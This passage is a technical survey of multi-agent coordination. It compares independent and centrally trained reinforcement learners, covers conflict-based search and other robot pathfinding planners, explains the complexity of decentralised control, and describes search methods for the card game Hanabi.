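The same researchers also tested some of the methods on two established tasks. In a foraging task where two agents must collect food together, independent Q-learning scored 0.994 and centrally trained PPO scored 0.984. The independent learners made 65% fewer failed attempts to pick up food. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, independent PPO made an average of 2.7 deliveries per episode, while centrally trained PPO made only 0.12. The centrally trained robots rarely got in each other's way, but only because they did so little. However, centrally trained PPO did better than independent PPO in the foraging task with three agents and a limited view.

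Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, tested 16 learning algorithms in 20 games where the agents' interests partly conflict. The games model business relationships, such as joint ventures and app stores. In the main comparison, each agent's reward included a share of its partners' payoffs. The best centrally trained algorithm and the best independent one compared as follows:

| Type of game | Better approach | Lead |
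|---|---|---|
| Interdependent partners | Centralised training | 4.8% |
| Building trust | Independent learning | 7.7% |
| Contributing to a group | Independent learning | 11.8% |
| Returning favours | Centralised training | 2.9%, within the margin of error |

Pant and Yu suggest that central training does worse when agents' actions change their relationship, for example by building or destroying trust, because the central estimates then have to keep adjusting. They did not test this explanation separately. Most rows of the table also compare different kinds of algorithm. The closest comparison is in the group games, where the two best performers were independent and centrally trained versions of the same method, soft actor-critic.

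Changing only the rewards could change which approach performed better. In the game based on Apple's App Store, independent learning led by 8.1% when each agent received only its own payoff. Centralised training led by 1.7% when agents also received part of their partners' payoffs, and by 3.5% when they all shared one reward. The leading approach changed between the first two reward schemes in 11 of the 20 games.

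In a six-agent game based on the open-source Apache project, three centrally trained methods broke down numerically in all 78 runs in which agents received some or all of their partners' payoffs. When each agent received only its own payoff, 35 of 39 runs succeeded. The experiments do not establish whether the cause was the link between the agents' payoffs, the greater variability of the rewards or their larger size.

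## Planning for the whole team: robot routing and Hanabi

The learners described so far had to discover by trial and error what their actions lead to. A central planner starts with a model of the task and uses it to work out what the whole team should do before anyone moves. In the climbing game, it would tell both agents to play high, and in the penalty game, it would pick left or right for both. If the model is right and the agents follow their instructions, they cannot miscoordinate.

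### The team as one decision-maker

In 1996, Craig Boutilier described a cooperative team that sees the whole state as a single decision-maker whose actions are the team's joint actions. Any planning method for one agent then also works for a team. A standard method, value iteration, repeatedly applies this rule to every state:

V(s) ← max over joint actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

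Here R is the average reward, P is the probability of reaching state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. Central Q-learning estimates the same values from experience. The planner calculates the averages directly from the model, so it can evaluate states the team has never visited.

Boutilier also considered agents that each compute the joint plan for themselves. They need no central computer while they act, but they must all break ties in the same way. For example, they could agree in advance on an order of joint actions and, when several are equally good, take the one that comes first. In the penalty game, both would then play left.

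The drawback is the number of joint actions. Twenty robots that can each move in four directions or wait have 5^20, or about 9.5 × 10^13, joint actions per step. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need more than 26 hours to update the value of one state. On a floor with 1,000 free squares, the robots can also stand in about 10^60 different arrangements. Practical planners therefore need shortcuts, and the main one in robot routing is to use the fact that most robots don't get in each other's way most of the time.

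### Routing robots without collisions

In multi-agent pathfinding, each robot has a start and a goal on a map. At every step it moves to a neighbouring square or waits, and no two robots may occupy the same square at once. The usual aim is to minimise the total number of steps the robots take to reach their goals. Versions of this problem arise in warehouses, video games and traffic control.

In *Conflict-based search for optimal multi-agent pathfinding*, Sharon, Stern and colleagues (2015) explain that planners traditionally searched over the positions of all the robots together. With many robots, this search soon runs out of time or memory. Their method, conflict-based search, plans for one robot at a time and considers combinations only where robots would collide.

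#### Two robots in a corridor

Suppose robots A and B both have to pass through square D of a corridor. Each needs three moves: one to a square next to D, one into D and one to its goal. The search first finds the shortest route for each robot, ignoring the other. It then checks the routes for collisions and finds that both robots would be in D after two moves.

One of them has to give way, but the planner doesn't yet know which choice is better. It therefore creates two new versions of the problem, each with one extra constraint, and replans only the robot that the constraint affects:

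| Version | Constraint | Steps for A | Steps for B | Total | Collision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 3 | 3 | 6 | yes, in D after step 2 |
| First branch | A may not be in D after step 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 | no |
| Second branch | B may not be in D after step 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | no |

In either branch, one robot waits one step and the total is 7. The planner always moves next to the version with the lowest total and stops when that version has no collisions.

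This procedure finds the best plan for two reasons. First, any plan without a collision must keep at least one of the robots out of D after step 2, so the two branches together include every valid plan. Second, each total is the lowest possible under that version's constraints, and adding constraints can never reduce it, so when the version with the lowest total has no collisions, no other version can lead to a better plan.

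The search can still be very long because each collision splits a version in two, so resolving 20 in a row could create about a million versions. The method works well on maps with corridors and bottlenecks but can be slow in large open spaces, where robots have many equally short routes and ruling out one collision often leads to another. Sharon and colleagues merge two robots that keep colliding into a single "meta-agent" and search over their joint moves, so the planner plans jointly only where the robots really interact. In their tests, this was up to ten times as fast as earlier methods.

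#### Faster planners

Finding the best plan is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every large problem. Planners for large teams therefore usually look for a good plan that may not be the best.

One approach plans for the robots in a fixed order. The first robot takes its shortest route and reserves each square for the time it will be there. Each later robot plans around the existing reservations. This is fast, but the order can make a solvable problem impossible. Suppose robot A's goal is in the middle of a single-lane corridor that robot B has to travel through. If A plans first and arrives first, it parks there and blocks B, although both could have reached their goals if B had gone first.

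Other planners rely on rules and do little searching. Push and Swap, for instance, uses standard sequences of moves to exchange two neighbouring robots. According to Sharon and colleagues, a variant called Push and Rotate always finds a plan if one exists, as long as at least two squares on the map are empty. Its routes may be far from the shortest. A designer can also make aisles one-way so that fewer robots meet head-on, though some robots then have to take detours.

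LaCAM, a more recent planner, searches over arrangements of the whole team but generates possible next arrangements only as needed, so it doesn't have to list every joint move. RHCR plans for robots that receive a new goal whenever they reach one. It prevents collisions only over the next few steps and replans regularly. For example, it may prevent collisions for the next ten steps but replan after five.

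### Planners and learners on the same maps

*POGEMA* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 methods on the same sets of maps. The central planners knew every robot's position and goal. Most of the learners had a map of the obstacles and some guidance towards their goals, but could see only nearby robots. If two robots tried to enter the same square, both stayed where they were.

In one setting, every robot had a single goal and all of them had to be at their goals at the same time. The table shows results for small puzzles, in which two to four robots had to make way for each other on a 5 × 5 map, and for one robot alone on a large city map:

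| Method | Approach | Puzzles solved | Total steps, puzzles | Steps, one robot in a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaCAM | central planner | 100% | 21 | 180 |
| SCRIMP | specialised learner, with communication | 85% | 78 | 756 |
| DCC | specialised learner, with communication | 74% | 94 | 190 |
| QPLEX | value factorisation | 51% | 235 | 795 |
| Independent Q-learning | independent learner | 47% | 250 | 1,097 |
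| VDN | value factorisation | 45% | 242 | 1,114 |
| MAMBA | learned model, with communication | 40% | 174 | 416 |
| QMIX | value factorisation | 35% | 253 | 1,056 |

Independent Q-learning solved less than half of the puzzles, but centralised training did not reliably do better. QPLEX's lead over independent Q-learning was four percentage points, which is within the margin of error, and QMIX did clearly worse. The study's text describes QMIX as the most cooperative of the general learning methods, which contradicts these figures. The gap in total steps between LaCAM and the learners probably comes largely from failed attempts, which run to the 128-step limit.

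The last column shows that coordination was only part of the problem. With no other robot on the map, the independent Q-learner still took six times as many steps as the planner. It had trained on random maps and mazes of about 20 × 20 squares, but the city maps measured 256 × 256. LaCAM calculates distances for each new map, so it doesn't need to generalise from training maps.

On crowded sections of city maps, the general learning methods solved no problems, even with 64 robots, the smallest team tested. A team fails the test if even one robot doesn't reach its goal. If each of 64 robots had a 99% chance of reaching its goal, independently of the others, all of them would succeed only 53% of the time.

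#### Robots that keep receiving new goals

The learners came closer to the planner when robots received a new goal each time they reached one, as in a warehouse. A stuck robot then loses its own deliveries, and perhaps those of the robots behind it, but the rest of the team can carry on. The next table shows how many goals the whole team reached per step:

| Method | City map, 64 robots | City map, 256 robots | Puzzles, 2–4 robots |
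|---|---|---|---|
| RHCR (central planner) | 1.57 | 5.13 | 0.54 |
| MATS-LP (hybrid) | 1.57 | 4.69 | 0.39 |
| Follower (hybrid) | 1.50 | 4.81 | 0.32 |
| QPLEX | 1.47 | 4.22 | 0.22 |
| QMIX | 1.36 | 4.03 | 0.23 |
| Independent Q-learning | 1.10 | 2.37 | 0.13 |

With 64 robots, independent Q-learners reached 70% as many goals as the planner's robots, but with 256 they reached only 46% as many. When the team grew from 192 to 256 robots, the independent learners improved only from 2.32 to 2.37 goals per step, which suggests that the extra robots mostly added to the congestion. The planner's team improved from 4.22 to 5.13 with the same increase in robots.

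The hybrids combine search and learning without a central controller. In Follower, each robot searches for its own route, and a learned policy decides how to follow it among the other robots. The search penalises routes through crowded areas, which spreads the robots over the map. Before every move in MATS-LP, each robot also searches through simulations of what the robots it can see might do next. This helped most in the puzzles, where robots have to anticipate one another. The learned parts of both hybrids come from independent PPO, so training them did not require the team's joint actions.

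All this simulation takes time, and Skrynnik and colleagues found that MATS-LP was the slowest method in this setting. But its computing time rose more slowly with team size than RHCR's, because each robot searches separately, whereas RHCR has to find moves that fit together for everyone. In the setting with one goal per robot, however, the computing time of LaCAM, which also plans centrally, scaled better than any learner's.

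### When the players know different things

A routing planner has information about every robot and every goal. Planning becomes much harder when each member of a team has private information and must act on it without sharing it. The planner can still prepare everyone's policy in advance, but each agent's policy can depend only on what that agent observes.

In 2002, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, measured how much harder this is. They asked whether a team with a known model and a fixed number of steps has a joint policy that earns at least a given average total. The answer depends on who observes what:

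| Situation | Complexity |
|---|---|
| One controller sees the full state | P-complete |
| One controller sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents each have their own observations | NEXP-complete |

The table applies when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Nobody has proved that PSPACE-complete problems need more than polynomial time, but P and NEXP are known to differ, so no algorithm can solve every problem in NEXP in polynomial time. If NEXP is also larger than the class of problems solvable in exponential time, as most experts believe, the hardest problems in NEXP take longer than exponential time in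 the worst case.

Counting policies gives an idea of the difficulty. Suppose each of two agents receives one of two observations after every step and chooses between two actions. A policy must specify an action for every sequence of observations the agent might have seen. With three decisions, there are seven such sequences, so each agent has 2^7 = 128 policies and the pair has 16,384 joint policies. With ten decisions, there are 1,023 sequences, and each agent has about 10^308 policies.

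The proof uses the puzzle of whether a huge square board can be tiled when some kinds of tile may not lie next to each other. Bernstein and colleagues turn this into a task for two agents. Each agent learns the position of one square and names a tile for it, without knowing which square the other was given. The agents lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square or incompatible tiles for neighbouring squares. To guarantee that they never lose a point, they must agree in advance on a correct tiling of the entire board. The description of the task stays short even if the board is enormous, because 20 binary digits can specify a width of a million squares. Finding a perfect joint policy for a task with such a short description is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle for the whole board.

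A controller that received both positions could choose two tiles that fit. Garrido-Merchán attributes the extra difficulty of the decentralised problem to the lack of a shared belief about the state, and points out that a communication channel that makes all observations public would remove this difficulty. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that adding communication did not change the worst-case complexity of any class of problems they studied. The two statements are compatible if messages are limited or carry a penalty, since the agents then also have to plan what to say and when. Goldman and Zilberstein also found that some tasks can be solved in polynomial time when the agents work towards a goal and don't affect each other's states or observations.

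### Search in Hanabi

The card game Hanabi is a popular test of planning with private information. Two to five players try to build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5, for a shared score of up to 25. Players hold their cards facing away from themselves, so each sees everyone's cards except its own. A player can spend one of the team's eight hint tokens to tell a teammate about that teammate's cards, or discard a card to recover a token. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) stresses that the game has no separate channel for communication. Hints are moves in the game, and every other move can also carry information if the players have agreed on what it means.

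#### One player searches

*Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2019) starts from a complete policy, called the blueprint, that all players know. The blueprint can be written by hand or learned through reinforcement learning. During the game, one player searches for a better move than the blueprint's while the others keep following the blueprint.

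Suppose the searching player, A, might have any of three hands. Under the blueprint, its partner B would discard a card if A held the first or third hand, and give a hint if A held the second. B discards, so A rules out the second hand. A then tries each of its about 20 possible moves in many simulated games that start from the remaining hands, with everyone following the blueprint after that move. A plays the move with the highest average score if it beats the blueprint's move by more than 0.05 points, and otherwise plays the blueprint's move.

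This is safe because B's policy is fixed. A knows exactly how B chooses its moves, so A can draw correct conclusions from them. B may misunderstand an unexpected move by A, since B interprets it according to the blueprint. But A's simulations include B's response, so A avoids moves that would mislead B too badly. A can also always choose the blueprint's move, so with perfect estimates it would never choose a move that lowers the team's expected score.

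With a limited number of simulated games, A can be wrong about which move is best. Lerer and colleagues prove that

expected score with search − expected score of the blueprint ≥ −2TΔ|A| / √N

where T is the maximum length of the game, Δ is the range of possible scores, |A| is the number of actions and N is the number of simulated games per move. The possible loss shrinks to zero as N grows, but the bound says little about realistic amounts of search. For 60 turns, 20 actions and scores between 0 and 25, 10,000 simulations per move give a possible loss of 600 points, far more than anyone can lose. The evidence that search helps in practice comes from the experiments.

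#### Both players search

If B also searches, A's reasoning no longer holds. B may have discarded because of its search, when under the blueprint it would have given a hint. A would then wrongly rule out the second hand, even though A may be holding it.

Lerer and colleagues tested this with SmartBot, a handwritten program that scores an average of 22.99 with two players. With one player searching, the score rose to 24.21. When both searched and each assumed that the other was following the blueprint, the score fell to about 14. (The players had to allow for some uncertainty about each other's policy, because otherwise they sometimes ruled out every possible hand.) When players left the blueprint only for a large expected gain, the score recovered to as much as 24.18, still below the score with a single searcher.

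Both players can search safely if each can work out what the other's search recommends. They use the same search procedure and the same random numbers, so B can repeat A's calculation. But A bases its search on B's cards, which B can't see. B must therefore repeat the search for every set of cards that A might be looking at, given what both players know. Early in a game there can be nearly 10 million such sets.

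The players make this manageable by postponing the calculation. After A's first move, a hint may reduce the 10 million possibilities to 100,000, and later moves may reduce them further. B follows the blueprint until the number falls below an agreed limit. Both players then work out what A's search would have recommended in each case. Both know when this happens, so they always agree on who may search.

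The average scores with two players were:

| Blueprint | No search | One player searches | Both search, coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot (handwritten) | 22.99 | 24.21 | 24.46 |
| Deep Q-network | 23.45 | 24.30 | 24.49 |
| SAD (learned) | 24.08 | 24.53 | 24.61 |

With SAD, the strongest blueprint, the share of perfect games rose from 56% to 71% with one searcher and to 75.5% with two. The second searcher improved results less than the first but added much more processor time. With SmartBot and a limit of 10,000 possibilities, a game took two hours of processor time with a single searcher and about 90 hours with coordinated search.

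#### Changing two moves at once

Search of this kind has the same weakness as a best-reply learner. If the blueprint in the climbing game had both agents playing middle, a single searcher would stay there, because switching to high raises the reward only if both agents switch. The theorem guarantees that search won't make the team do worse, but not that it will find an improvement that requires two agents to change at once. In Hanabi, for example, an unusual hint may be valuable only if the partner responds in an unusual way.

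Fickinger, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, looked for such pairs of changes. There are about 20^20, or 10^26, two-move joint policies, too many to check one by one, so they briefly retrained the players' network during the game on simulated continuations of the current position. The retraining uses only information that all players share, so in principle every player could repeat it and arrive at the same new policy. In the experiments, the program ran it once and gave the result to both players.

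Their blueprint, trained with independent Q-learning, scored 24.23 without search, close to the 24.29 of a comparable policy trained with value decomposition. Independent learners can therefore develop very good conventions for Hanabi, at least when they practise together in a simulator and learn from a shared store of games.

In ordinary Hanabi, the new joint search scored 24.62 with the same blueprint that Lerer and colleagues' coordinated search used to score 24.61, which is no real difference. In a harder version with only two hint tokens, the share of perfect games was 17.5% without search, 26.9% with the older search and 31.0% with the new one. Searching for joint changes therefore seems to help more when the blueprint is further from perfect. The new search takes about 180 seconds per move, while the older search takes about four when only one player searches.

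#### Codes agreed in advance

With more players, the highest scores come from handwritten "hat-coding" strategies, named after a family of logic puzzles. In these strategies, one hint gives every teammate a separate instruction. Suppose the players have numbered eight possible instructions from 0 to 7 and agreed on a rule that assigns one to any visible hand. Player A sees that B, C and D need instructions 3, 5 and 6. These add up to 14, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 8, so A gives the hint that stands for 6. B can see C's and D's hands, so it knows their instructions add up to 11, and only 3 brings the total to a number that leaves a remainder of 6. C and D work out their own instructions in the same way.

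In Lerer and colleagues' tests, one such program averaged 24.20 with three players, 24.83 with four and 24.89 with five. When one player also used search, the averages rose to 24.83, 24.96 and 24.94. Some consider the codes contrary to the spirit of the game because the hints no longer have their literal meaning. The codes show how much a team can gain by fixing its conventions before play starts instead of discovering them by trial and error.

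In March 2022, *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* still listed 24.83 and 24.96 as the best scores for three and four players. Such scores leave little room for improvement, especially since some shuffles of the deck make a perfect game impossible. They all come from teams that prepared together. These search methods don't solve the problem of playing with strangers, because they need to know the partners' policy.

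### When to plan and when to learn

A planner needs a model, but in practice so do many learners. The robots in the routing tests and the Hanabi players all trained in simulators. A designer who has a good simulator can often use it for planning too, so not needing a model is an advantage only for agents that learn in the real world. A planner's model must also include its teammates. Lerer and colleagues assume perfect knowledge of the other agents' policies. They consider this reasonable for a factory's robots or for self-driving cars from a single company, but it would not hold for cars from rival companies.

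Search can be too slow to use even when the model is perfect. *Evolving Agents for the Hanabi 2018 CIG Competition* (2018) describes tree-search players that took about ten seconds per move, while competition entries were expected to move within 40 milliseconds. A trained network or a table of Q-values can usually respond that fast. *Learned Belief Search* (2021) identifies the amount of computation required as a major limitation of earlier search methods for games with hidden information.

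A team can also do the search beforehand and learn from the results. Lerer and colleagues trained a network to imitate a searching player, using 1.3 million games played with SmartBot as the blueprint. The network scored 23.32 without search during play, compared with 22.99 for SmartBot and 24.21 for the searching player. It kept about a quarter of the gain from search while using a small fraction of the computation per move.

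Planning can work better than learning even for large teams. LaCAM coordinated hundreds of robots, while independent Q-learners got in each other's way. Team size matters less than whether the planner can divide the task into parts that rarely affect each other. Hidden information makes this difficult, and Lerer and colleagues found that coordinated search required much more computation with each additional Hanabi player.

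A planner can cope with changing conditions by replanning, as RHCR does every few steps. Skrynnik and colleagues report that in several train-scheduling competitions, central planners beat reinforcement learning by a wide margin in both quality and speed, even though random events disrupted the schedules. The planners knew how the railway worked and could respond to each disruption. But if the rules change in a way that nobody has modelled, replanning with the old model repeats the same mistake, while an agent that is still learning can adapt. A policy that stopped learning after training lacks this advantage, as the routing robots' results on unfamiliar maps showed.

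Communication matters most when miscoordination carries a large penalty. Suppose a central planner tells both agents in the climbing game to play high, and an agent that receives no message plays middle. If every message arrives, the team earns 11. If each message independently has a 10% chance of getting lost, one agent plays high while the other plays middle in 18% of rounds, which scores −30, and the average falls to about 3.6. The agents would do better to ignore the planner and always play middle, which earns 7. Following the planner is better only if fewer than about 5% of messages get lost. If a mismatch scored 0 instead of −30, following the planner would still beat always playing middle with up to about a fifth of messages lost.
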